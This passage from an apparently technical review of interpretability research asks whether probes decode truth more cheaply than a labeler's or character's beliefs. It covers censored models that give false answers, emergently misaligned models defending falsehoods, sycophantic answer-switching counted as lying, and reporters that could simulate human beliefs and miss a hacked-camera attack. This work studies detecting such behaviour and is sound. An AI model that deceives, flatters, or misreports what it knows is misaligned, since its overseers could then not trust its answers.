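| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

The four combinations are equally common, as a fair comparison requires.

The main model was Mistral-7B-Instruct. The probes used the outputs of single *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions, rather than whole activations. The model has 1,024 heads, each of which outputs 128 numbers. Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for each label to each head's output at the last token. They also fitted probes to choose among all four combinations of the labels. The table gives the best heads' average accuracy over 100 random divisions of the data.

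| Label | Layer of the best head | Accuracy, percent | Guessing, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's belief | 14 | 97.8 | 50 |
| Protagonist's belief | 10 | 78.3 | 50 |
| Both at once | 12 | 79.0 | 25 |

Probes on many attention heads predicted the observer's belief well, but on most heads they predicted the protagonist's belief no better than guessing. A probe that is always equally confident has a loss of at least 0.15 bits per label if it is right 97.8 percent of the time, and at least 0.75 bits if it is right 78.3 percent of the time.

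Truth looks much easier to decode than the character's belief here, but accuracy at one training size doesn't show how many labels either probe needed. The two figures also come from different heads, so the probes read different activations. Mistral answered only 33 percent of the belief questions correctly when the protagonist didn't know about the change, compared with 95 percent when the protagonist did, so in many stories it may never have inferred what the protagonist believed. GPT-4 answered 98 percent of the questions about unaware protagonists correctly, so the gap between the two labels could be much smaller in a more capable model.

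### What the probe may be adding

Noor believes a statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. A linear probe can't compute this from separate signals for "true" and "saw", so an accuracy of 78.3 percent suggests that the model has already combined the two in a few heads.

The four-way probe is weaker evidence than it seems that a head represents Noor's belief. The probe has a separate set of weights for each combination, computes four scores and picks the highest. If a head's output contains only the two separate signals, the four combinations lie at the corners of a square, and each corner can have its own linear score that is highest there. The probe could then identify all four combinations, and from them Noor's belief, even though the head doesn't represent that belief.

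The same doubt applies to nonlinear probes. Zhu and colleagues replaced the linear probes with networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, and accuracy rose overall. They interpret the gain as a sign of more complex structure in the activations, but show it only in a heat map and don't state its size. A hidden layer can combine "true" with "saw" by itself, so some of the gain could come from the probe.

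Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the directions they found influence the model's answers. While the model was answering, they added a multiple of a probe's weights to the outputs of the most predictive heads. Pushing toward "the protagonist believes this" barely changed accuracy on the false-belief questions, from 33 to 30 percent. Pushing toward "the protagonist believes this and it is false", a direction from the four-way probe, raised accuracy to 66 percent. Random directions left accuracy at 33 percent.

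| Model | Protagonist knows, before and after | Protagonist doesn't know, before and after | Both versions right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95%; 85% | 33%; 66% | 31%; 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73%; 63% | 47%; 74% | 37%; 38% |

The share of stories for which DeepSeek answered both versions correctly barely changed. The intervention seems mostly to have pushed its answers toward the earlier state of affairs, whether or not the protagonist knew it had changed. Mistral did improve at telling the two versions apart. The directions also raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy on ToMi, a test with very different stories, from 63.8 to 71.0 percent. These experiments show that the heads affect the answer, which probing alone can't show, but they don't measure how many labels or bits it takes to find the directions.

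### Later probes and their controls

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues extended this work to models of different sizes and training methods, and to different prompts. Larger and fine-tuned models represented beliefs better, but changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning could make the beliefs harder to decode. Decoding difficulty measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) studied models that process video, where the same kind of probe accurately predicted the protagonist's belief from many heads.

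*CARD* (2026) examines models that process images and text. Its probes distinguished true beliefs from false ones with 91.6 to 100 percent accuracy, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored 47.4 to 52.0 percent. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and any spurious cue, so a probe that had only found a telltale word would also pass this test. *CARD* is therefore mistaken in arguing that the shuffled-label probes would have done well if the real ones relied on spurious cues. *CARD* also includes a more useful control, which gives the model the same image and caption in both conditions so that only the text about the belief differs.

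### Where the model keeps a belief

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used even simpler texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for small sets of directions in a model's activations that change its answer when an experimenter copies the values along them from one prompt into another. Directions that controlled the color in answers about Anna's belief had 87 to 95 percent as much control over answers about the real cup. The models apparently represent the believed color and the real color in much the same way.

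A different set of directions, at the last token of the question, determines which color the model gives. Copying these directions switched the answer from the real color to the believed one, or the reverse, in every test. Removing the belief directions from the model OLMo-2 reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 95.6 percent to zero.

A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct classified the color as believed or real from the color word's activation, with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28. But the directions that control the color at that position don't distinguish belief from reality. Ease of decoding is therefore a poor guide to which representation the model uses for its answer.

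These results make the choice of token position more important. At the end of a question, the model is about to produce the answer, which gives the believed color an advantage if the question is about Anna and the real color an advantage if it is about the cup. Measuring both before any question avoids this, but the activations may not yet contain a belief that the model has to infer. For example, if the text says that Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but didn't see anyone repaint it red, the model has to work out what she believes. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model does this by looking back to what the character could see. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model rereads such values from the text when a question requires them. A model could then have everything a human simulator needs without its activations already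 containing the answer a probe is looking for.

### Outdated photographs and Python variables

A probe for a character's belief could be detecting something more general. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares false-belief stories with stories about photographs that no longer match the scene. It also includes a third task in Python, where a copied list keeps its old value when the original changes, but a second name for the same list reflects the change.

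One experiment replaced each attention head's output in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with that head's output on a matching prompt and measured how the answer changed. The heads whose effects depended on whether a belief was outdated were mostly the same heads that mattered for outdated photographs and copied lists. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.87 with those for code.

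They then steered 22 of these heads while the model answered questions about beliefs. Directions computed from photograph stories shifted the answer by 23.2 in the model's raw scores, slightly more than the 20.9 from directions computed from belief stories. The belief directions transferred less well to other kinds of questions. They had 68 percent of the photograph directions' effect on photograph questions and 36 percent of the code directions' effect on Python questions.

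If a character's belief is easy to decode in such stories, this may be because the model tracks outdated records of any kind. That could still help a human simulator in the example of the diamond vault, where the person believes whatever a hacked camera shows. It would help little in predicting that someone thinks Reno is east of San Diego, because that mistake doesn't come from outdated information. Photograph stories would make a good control in a comparison of decoding difficulty.

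### Alice's opinion of a film

In the studies described so far, the experimenters chose which label a probe should learn. Contrast-consistent search, introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), trains a probe without labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can perfectly satisfy the method's consistency requirement. They then tested which property such methods find in practice.

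One experiment tested whether unsupervised methods could find the sentiment of film reviews in the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When each review was followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, the methods found Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment they had found without this sentence. Similarly, when half of the prompts ended in "Banana" and half in "Shed", several methods sorted the reviews by the last word and did no better than chance at sentiment.

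In another experiment, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt included examples in which Alice answered wrongly only when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answer, and the rest mostly predicted the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. Other unsupervised methods usually found the correct topic.

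Farquhar and colleagues caution that the direction may not represent Alice's opinion. In the film experiment, the prompt contains a second verdict after Alice's, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the two words match. The prompt also contains Alice's opinion, so a baseline using word counts could predict it perfectly.

### Prominent and cheap are different properties

The unsupervised methods found whatever was most prominent, meaning roughly whatever made the activations vary most, so their results don't show that Alice's opinion was easier to decode than the truth. A linear probe trained with truth labels worked well in all of the experiments, so the truth could still be decoded.

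A feature can be easy to decode even if it isn't the most prominent one in the activations. Suppose, as an invented example, that one direction has the value 10 or −10 depending on Alice's opinion, and a perpendicular direction has the value 2 or −2 depending on the truth. Both have added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance is 100.25 along the opinion direction and 4.25 along the truth direction, so a method that looks for the largest variation finds the opinion direction. A probe that uses only the truth direction would still make just one mistake in about 30,000, because each value is four standard deviations from the midpoint.

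The number of labels needed depends on the probe. The simplest probe is the difference between class means. When it is fit to *n* truth labels, the means differ by 4 in the truth direction, which contributes 4 × 2 = 8 to the size of a score. The means also differ in the opinion direction, typically by 20/√*n*, because Alice will by chance have liked slightly more of one class than of the other. This contributes 200/√*n*, which falls to 8 only at 625 labels. The same probe needs only a few labels to learn Alice's opinion.

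Suppose we divide the activations along each direction by their standard deviation, which requires no labels. The truth then contributes about 1.9 and the opinion about 2/√*n*, so with 20 labels the truth contributes about four times as much. Almost all of the difference in the number of labels needed came from the scale of the activations. In a real model the improvement would be smaller, because rescaling thousands of directions also magnifies the noise in those that contain nothing useful.

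A label that matches the largest variation takes few bits to learn, as with contrastive representation clustering, but a less prominent label doesn't necessarily take many. To compare how easily Alice's opinions and the truth can be decoded in the film experiment, Farquhar and colleagues would have had to train probes on both and count the labels or bits that each needed.

### Playing Darwin

Historical figures held mistaken beliefs that a story or prompt doesn't have to spell out. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote several kinds of statements, with 120 of each kind. These are examples for Darwin.

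| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Light travels through the luminiferous aether | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between falsehoods Darwin would have believed, such as the existence of the aether, and falsehoods he would have rejected, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. If playing Darwin changes what the model represents as true, the model should begin to represent the first kind as truer than the second.

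Some of the models only received a prompt describing the persona or a list of biographical facts. Others were fine-tuned on 300 answers in the persona's voice. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trains it on descriptions of itself in character. For comparison, the study also included *emergently misaligned* models, which behave badly in many situations after training on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical advice.

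The truth probe was a linear probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. To compare models, the researchers rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The table shows how much the scores of the relevant falsehoods rose on this scale. It also gives the results of two behavioral tests, in which the model had to defend a false claim when challenged and answer a question that depended on it.

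| Training | Rise, Llama | Rise, Qwen | Defends the claim, Llama | Defends the claim, Qwen | Reasons from the claim, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14.2% | 17.3% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 0.09 | 62.3% | 41.6% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 43% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, Llama identified itself as the persona in 98.4 percent of its answers when asked who it was, but the probe's truth score for falsehoods the persona would believe, such as the aether for Darwin, rose by only 0.05. These falsehoods averaged 0.43 after training, so most of that score was probably there before. This fits the worry that the probe partly measures plausibility.

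The rows aren't strictly comparable. The 0.28 comes from statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible for them, not from outdated science. The 0.12 is a rise relative to falsehoods that the persona would reject. It was measured at layer 30, while the 0.28 was measured at layer 56, where the figure for Open Character Training is 0.20. The misaligned models still changed more, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

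The researchers tested how much the persona mattered in prompts made of biographical facts. With 32 facts about the persona, Llama's raw probe score for falsehoods the persona would believe rose by 0.88 relative to falsehoods the persona would reject. Facts about other historical people produced a gain of 0.67, so roughly three quarters of the effect appeared without any information about the persona. Unrelated encyclopedia facts produced a gain of about 0.35. On Qwen, only facts about the persona had a positive effect.

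### When the truth direction turns

Fine-tuning can change the direction that separates true from false statements, so a probe trained on the original model may be inaccurate on the fine-tuned one. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new truth probe on each fine-tuned model. They compared the weights of the old and new probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

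At layer 56 of Llama, the similarity was 0.82 on average after persona fine-tuning, 0.58 for the misaligned model and 0.40 after Open Character Training. At layer 30, it was 0.97 after persona fine-tuning. The researchers take the larger rotation in the misaligned model as a sign that its training changed its worldview, while role-play only selected a character. But the direction rotated even further after Open Character Training, where the falsehoods rose less. The amount of rotation is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a model's worldview has changed.

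The size of the rise also depends heavily on the choice of probe. For Open Character Training on Llama at layer 56, the rise was 0.20 with new probes and 0.04 with the original probe. Keeping the original direction and recomputing only where 0 and 1 lie on it gave 0.39. For the misaligned Llama, the rise for denials of atrocities was 0.29 with the new probe and 0.48 with the original one. All of these figures are positive, so something real probably changed.

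A separate probe came closer to decoding the persona's beliefs. Given only false statements, it predicted with 95.2 percent accuracy whether the persona would accept them. Its direction was almost perpendicular to that of the truth probe, with a cosine of −0.003. This is not very surprising, because a direction that separates true statements from false ones is of little use when every statement is false.

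The researchers' truth probes for the fine-tuned personas were about 96 percent accurate, close to the 95.2 percent of the probe for the persona's beliefs. That doesn't mean that truth and the persona's beliefs are equally easy to decode. The researchers trained the truth probes on ordinary factual statements and the belief probe on outdated or absurd ones, and a language model wrote the two kinds of falsehood from different instructions. Differences in wording or subject could account for some of the belief probe's accuracy, and a baseline trained on word counts would show how much.

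### Standing by a false claim

In the first behavioral test, the model asserts one of the persona's false beliefs, and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After persona fine-tuning, Llama usually backed down without dropping the role. In one example from the role-play study, the model, playing Darwin, answers that he is no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty about the aether. The model defended a statement 64.9 percent of the time when it was true and acceptable to the persona, 14.2 percent when it was false but the persona would believe it, and 0.5 percent when it was false and the persona would reject it.

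The behavior and the probe scores agree to some extent. The model defended about 7 percent of the persona's false beliefs that scored one standard deviation below the average on the probe, and 27 percent of those that scored one standard deviation above it. The misaligned models showed no such relationship within a category of statement. They also defended false claims about harmless subjects at high rates, so some of this behavior is unrelated to misaligned content. Llama trained with Open Character Training defended false claims slightly more often than the misaligned model did, although its probe scores rose less. A model can defend a claim for reasons other than representing it as true, for example because it has learned to stay in character.

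A rise of 0.28 means that some falsehoods moved toward the true statements along one direction. None of these results measure how hard the truth is to decode. Truth probes trained on the misaligned models still had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99, so a linear probe could separate true from false statements almost as well as before. It is unknown whether the probe needed more labels to do so.

### Models trained to deny facts

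Developers sometimes train models to give false answers for political reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers about these subjects but occasionally answer correctly. Fine-tuning the smaller model on honest answers about other subjects raised the share of relevant facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26 to 73 percent, so it must already have stored many of the facts it had been leaving out.

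The researchers trained linear probes on 306 pairs of conversations about unrelated subjects. In each pair, the model gives the same reply, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user has asked for accurate information in one conversation and false information in the other. The researchers then tested how well the probes could pick out the false answers about censored subjects. On the smaller model, the probes did nearly as well as asking the model itself to judge each answer, but on the larger one they did worse.

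This suggests that finding the false answers takes few or no labels from the censored subjects. But the sentence about the blue whale is true in both conversations, so the probe learned to recognize a request for falsehoods rather than a false sentence. It may detect whether the model is misleading someone, not whether what it says is true. The researchers also left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, which makes the labels more reliable but probably removes the hardest cases.

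The official account of each event could serve as a belief label, since the censored answers tend to repeat it. The study has no probe for the official account, so it does not compare how easily that account and the truth can be decoded.

### Datasets that could give a cost

The stories that Zhu and colleagues used need the fewest changes because they already have two balanced labels for the same text. An experimenter could compute an online code for each label from whole activations instead of the best attention heads, using a newer model that answers the false-belief questions correctly. Repeating this with photograph stories would show how much of the code length for the protagonist's label is specific to beliefs. Measuring at the end of the story as well as after the statement would show whether the model works out the belief before the statement calls for it. At the end of the story,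 the label would have to be the content of the belief, such as oat or almond milk.

The role-play statements also cover all four combinations of truth and the persona's belief, with 120 statements per combination for each of the 15 personas. These 7,200 statements are enough to detect an average difference of about 0.024 bits, on the same assumptions as for the quirky datasets. However, the researchers didn't match the subjects of the true statements a persona would accept to those of the true statements it would reject, so a probe might predict the persona's beliefs from the subject alone.

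Giving the same statement to different personas would prevent this. Darwin would reject the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, but an Athenian chronicler would accept it. If half of the personas accept each statement, its wording no longer predicts the belief label, and a probe has to use what the model represents about the persona. The truth label is the same for every persona, so all versions of a statement should go into the same block of the online code.

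## What a difference in cost does and does not imply

Even if truth were easier to decode than the labeler's beliefs in every dataset discussed so far, it would not follow that a model trained on human answers will become a truthful reporter. That conclusion also assumes that the truth probe actually detects truth, that training finds whatever a probe finds easily, and that truth remains easier to decode in stronger models. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the others are true.

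### Truth and informed belief

An experimenter can write truth labels only for questions that someone can answer, and on those questions the truth is also what well-informed people believe. A probe fitted to such labels may have learned to predict what an expert would say. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise this doubt about their own truth probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They think the probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts, because pretraining consists largely of imitating human text.

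This doesn't undermine a comparison with one particular labeler. If the experimenter knows that Reno is west of San Diego and the labeler doesn't, a probe that gets such questions right isn't predicting that labeler. A difference in cost is then evidence about how the model represents that labeler's mistakes. It isn't evidence about questions on which the experts are wrong or have no opinion, which is where developers most need an honest reporter.

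Christiano and colleagues consider how far better labels could push this boundary. In their vault example, a person who operates the vault and tampers with the camera can label cases that would fool someone who only watches. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong and so does worse than the direct translator. A reporter that checks all 100 flaws, as an unusually thorough observer would, gets it right. Better labels therefore rule out the first reporter but not the second, which matches the translator on every training question and still misses an attack based on physics that no human knows.

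Questions that experts have recently changed their minds about would allow a partial test. Suppose a model was trained only on text from before the change, and a probe was fitted to its activations on uncontroversial facts. If the probe classified the new answer as true, it would have to be tracking more than accepted belief. But there are few such questions, and the test works only if the model has inferred the new answer from the older text.

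### Rewording, negation and instructions

A probe that detects truth should work however a statement is worded. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, rearranged their word order, and translated them into French and Spanish. They fitted new probes to each altered version, so a poor score can't be explained by probes failing to transfer from the original wording. On simple facts, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the statements were altered. The score fell as the statements became less predictable to the model, for both linear and nonlinear probes. The same happened when the researchers asked the model directly whether each statement was true. On exam questions, the score fell about as steeply for questions the model normally answers correctly as for the full set.

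A codelength measured on tidy sentences may underestimate the codelength for untidy ones. But heavy typos and bad machine translation can make a statement hard for anyone to judge, so they might make a labeler's belief as hard to decode as truth. Haller and colleagues fitted no belief probes, so it is unknown how untidy text affects the ranking of truth and belief.

Several groups have tested probes on negated statements, and their results are fairly consistent. Bao and colleagues fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is lenient. The probes succeeded on no topics with Llama-2-7B, four each with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B.

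The layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that a probe fitted to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" is nearly perfect by layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B. On negated statements, however, it almost always ranks false ones above true ones from layer 4 to layer 10, and it gets them right only from the middle layers on. In the early layers it is presumably detecting that Paris and France belong together, which makes the affirmative sentence true and the negated one false. Garg reports a similar reversal for published probes fitted to statements that one number is larger than another. When tested on statements that one number is smaller, the probe for a model with 13 billion parameters was right 7 percent of the time and the probe for one with 70 billion was right 55 percent of the time, while a baseline that used only the wording was never right.

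Haller and colleagues found that nonlinear probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals when fitted directly to the negated ones. So the information is present in both forms, but not always along the same direction. As with the two personas, a joint code for affirmative and negated statements would show whether one probe works for both.

Bao and colleagues found more favorable results. Their probes, fitted to simple statements, also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on exam and trivia questions. Putting wrong answers among the worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference. For trivia, they sampled 20 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, of which 55 percent were correct. The probe accepted 80 percent of the answers, and 64 percent of those were correct, so only about 20 percent of the rejected answers were correct. Probes on a copy of the model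 with random weights had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on a task where probes on the trained model scored 1.0, so the distinction did not come from the probes themselves.

Instructions can help probes as well as harm them. Without an instruction, probes fitted to two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to statements about cities. When the prompt included a question about whether the statement was correct, their average AUROC on those statements was 0.96. Even with instructions, probes transferred poorly to tasks that require keeping count, such as judging whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. On that task, a probe fitted to the task itself had an AUROC of 0.82, while a probe fitted to lists of two cities, which the model can check without really counting, had an AUROC of only 0.57.

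A truth probe can still work after a model is fine-tuned. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned models. Its AUROC on new statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, but it typically caught only half of the positive examples at a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

There is good evidence that capable models have a fairly general representation of something close to truth for plain facts. The evidence is much weaker for answers that take several steps to work out, which people are also more likely to get wrong.

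### When someone else's beliefs are involved

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements that were true by definition, in fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgments. Probes fitted to any one of these kinds worked well on the others, but failed on two datasets in which another person's beliefs or expectations mattered.

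The first consists of sycophantic answers. The model answers a science question, then answers it again after a user with impressive credentials names a preferred option. Ying and colleagues count it as a lie if the model switches to the user's option. Probes fitted to the other kinds of truth, except ethics, had an AUROC of 0.62 here, compared with 0.74 in the base model, before it was trained as an assistant. This is worrying, because a sycophantic model does roughly what a human simulator does. However, the labels record whether the model abandoned its first answer, which may have been wrong, so the result isn't strictly a failure to read truth.

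In the second dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count the true ones as lies. With these labels, a probe that followed only truth would score near 0, and one that followed only the user's expectation near 1. The probes fitted to ordinary truth scored about 0.55, so they followed neither consistently.

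A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training sets fail to find it. But one of those datasets reverses the labels, so the joint probe can't be tracking truth alone. It seems to track something closer to honesty as the listener would understand it. Training on such a mixture would blur the distinction between truth and belief, which a comparison of the two needs.

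They also found a better way to compare probes. If *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, their measure is

*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ᵦ / √[(*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ₐ)(*w*ᵦᵀΣ*w*ᵦ)].

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the cosine between their weights accounted for 56 percent. Two probes can have nearly perpendicular weights and still give similar scores if their weights differ mainly in directions along which the activations hardly vary. The nearly perpendicular truth directions found under different instructions are therefore weaker evidence of separate representations than they appear.

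### What a probe gets for free

Even if the probe does read truth, and needs fewer labels to do so than to read the labeler's beliefs, the same difference may not hold for fine-tuning, which can change the model's own computation. For example, a probe might need many labels to learn the labeler's beliefs because it has to combine the truth with a cue for when the labeler goes wrong. Fine-tuning might need only a small adjustment to an early layer, after which the later layers would combine the two. The truth may also be easy to read from an activation that has little influence on the model's answers.

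How much a measured difference in cost matters depends on how developers build the reporter. In the basic design that Christiano and colleagues describe, the reporter is a second output attached to the predictor and shares its computation. If developers freeze the predictor and train only a small output of the same form as the probe, training the reporter is the same procedure as fitting the probe. The difference is then about as relevant as it could be. It becomes less relevant as training changes more of the model.

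Ying and colleagues tested whether the directions they found affect a model's answers by adding each one to part of the output of layer 15 in Llama 8B. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type. The effects were small. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-odds of the correct answer by an average of 0.05, or about 5 percent in odds, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07, or about 7 percent. The test may also have been unfair to the general direction, which mixed factual truth with sycophancy. Still, a direction can separate true from false statements very accurately without making the model favor true answers.

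A probe may find a direction that the model's output doesn't yet depend on. A little training might be enough to connect such a direction to the output, but probing doesn't measure how much is needed. An experimenter should therefore measure this separately, by fine-tuning one copy of the model on truth labels and another on belief labels and comparing the excess description lengths.

Training can favor a reporter that takes more bits to learn if it fits the labels better. In the invented example, the probe had to learn 265 fewer bits for truth than for belief. The same difference might hold for training a reporter. If it did, and both reporters were 99 percent confident, the human simulator would fit each of the labeler's mistakes about 6.6 bits better, so about forty mistakes would cancel truth's advantage.

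### Cheap labels and good ones

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when a strong model, the student, trains on the sometimes mistaken labels of a weaker model, its supervisor. The student might learn to copy the supervisor's errors. But Mallen and Belrose recount that the student could end up more accurate than its labels, which were often less than 90 percent accurate. Burns and colleagues concluded that large pretrained models often have a bias toward correct answers.

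A student that outperforms its labels can't be copying every error, but it may still be reporting what the supervisor believes rather than what is true. Suppose that 20 of every 100 labels are wrong, 12 because of a consistent misconception and 8 because of careless slips. A student that learned the misconception and ignored the slips would be right 88 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for its labels, and would simulate the supervisor's beliefs perfectly. To tell which the student reports, an experimenter has to check whether its remaining errors are the supervisor's systematic ones.

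Burns and colleagues also found that adding a loss term based on the student's confidence improved its results. Mallen and Belrose found that the term helped little, which agrees with what Burns and colleagues found for smaller models.

Developers can usually afford some reliable labels too. Mallen and Belrose priced a reliable label at $1 and a label from a model with half a billion parameters at $0.10. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B first on the cheap labels and then on the reliable ones. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three datasets.

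| Budget | Accuracy, percent | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 | All |
| $65 | 70 | All |
| $257 | 77 | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82 | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87 | None |

Buying only cheap labels worked best on a small budget, and buying only reliable ones worked best on a large budget. In between, a mixture worked better than either. The same model with the same activations ended up more or less truthful depending on how its developers spent their budget, so no probe could have predicted how truthful it would be.

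Larger models needed fewer reliable labels. On a broad set of exam questions, 1,024 reliable labels didn't consistently bring out Llama-3 8B's full ability, while 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent accuracy with about ten. All three are old models now, and GPT-4o-mini may have had other advantages, such as training that made exam questions especially easy. But the trend supports a modest version of the original inference, that if the truth is easy to decode, a few reliable labels may be enough to make the model report it.

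The number of reliable labels needed depends on which questions get them. In the invented example, 10,000 labels from someone who is wrong 1 percent of the time contain 100 mistakes, which favor the human simulator by 663 bits. After subtracting the truthful reporter's initial advantage, it is 398 bits behind. Each reliable label on a question that the labeler would get wrong favors the truthful reporter by 6.6 bits, so 60 of these would be enough. If the developers chose questions at random, they would need about 6,000 reliable labels to get those 60.

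Mallen and Belrose tried to improve the selection by buying reliable labels for the questions on which the model was least certain after training on the cheap labels. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77 to 79 percent, a small gain given the variation between runs. With larger budgets it made no difference. A model that has thoroughly learned the labeler's misconception will be confident about the Reno question, so this method won't select it for a reliable label.

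### Errors that follow a rule

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested more directly whether training favors truth. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the two solutions equal probability. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the experiment and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

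The measured preference for correct solutions depends on which wrong ones they are compared with. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each of five possible wrong ones 0.1. The correct solution is five times as likely as any single wrong one, but the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the wrong ones that his error generator could produce. In a model with 86 million parameters trained on random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0 percent. Comparing it with only the wrong solution that had appeared in training would have given 77.6 percent.

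When the errors followed a consistent rule, the correct solution had no advantage. Models preferred it in 43.5 to 48.8 percent of pairs, depending on their size, and in 46.7 to 49.3 percent when both solutions had the same length. Their preference depended on how often the false rule appeared. When 60 percent of the examples followed it, models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs, and when 80 percent did, they preferred it in 90 percent.

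One of Krestnikov's experiments varied the description length of the false rule, which replaced a product *a*·*b* with *a*·*b* + *T*[|*a*| mod *L*], where *T* is a fixed table of *L* numbers. A larger table takes more bits to describe, so a learner biased toward short descriptions should have favored the correct answer more as *L* grew. For *L* equal to 1, 4, 16 and 64, the correct share in the 86-million-parameter model was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent. Krestnikov withdrew his earlier claim that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the falsehood. However, the models hadn't fully learned the larger tables, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a complex rule they had fully learned. He also can't explain why the correct answer still had a small advantage with *L* equal to 1, even though the false rule is then perfectly consistent.

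How well a model could predict the error mattered more. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct share was 54 to 57 percent when the wrong answer was a random choice from a set of possibilities, and 43 to 45 percent when a digit visible in the problem determined the choice. The lower share doesn't mean that the models had come to prefer the false answer. They may just have become less sure of the correct one. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65 percent of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected.

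These experiments differ from training a reporter in two important ways. The models started with no knowledge of arithmetic, whereas a reporter starts from a model that already knows a great deal. They also saw two contradictory answers to every problem, with nothing to indicate which source each came from, whereas a reporter's labels are consistent wherever the labeler is right. The experiments are still evidence against the idea that next-word prediction by itself favors truth over a consistent misconception, and a labeler like Bob, whose errors follow one rule, is the hard case.

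A better test of the link between decoding and training would use many error rules. For each one, the experimenter would measure how easily a probe decodes the truth and the labeler's answers, fine-tune the model only on questions where the two agree, and then check which answer it gives where they differ. If the model usually gave the answer that was easier to decode, and did so more reliably as the difference in difficulty grew, that would directly support the inference. Marty and colleagues made a successful prediction of this kind for small image networks, but a language model might behave differently.

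### Stronger models and stranger concepts

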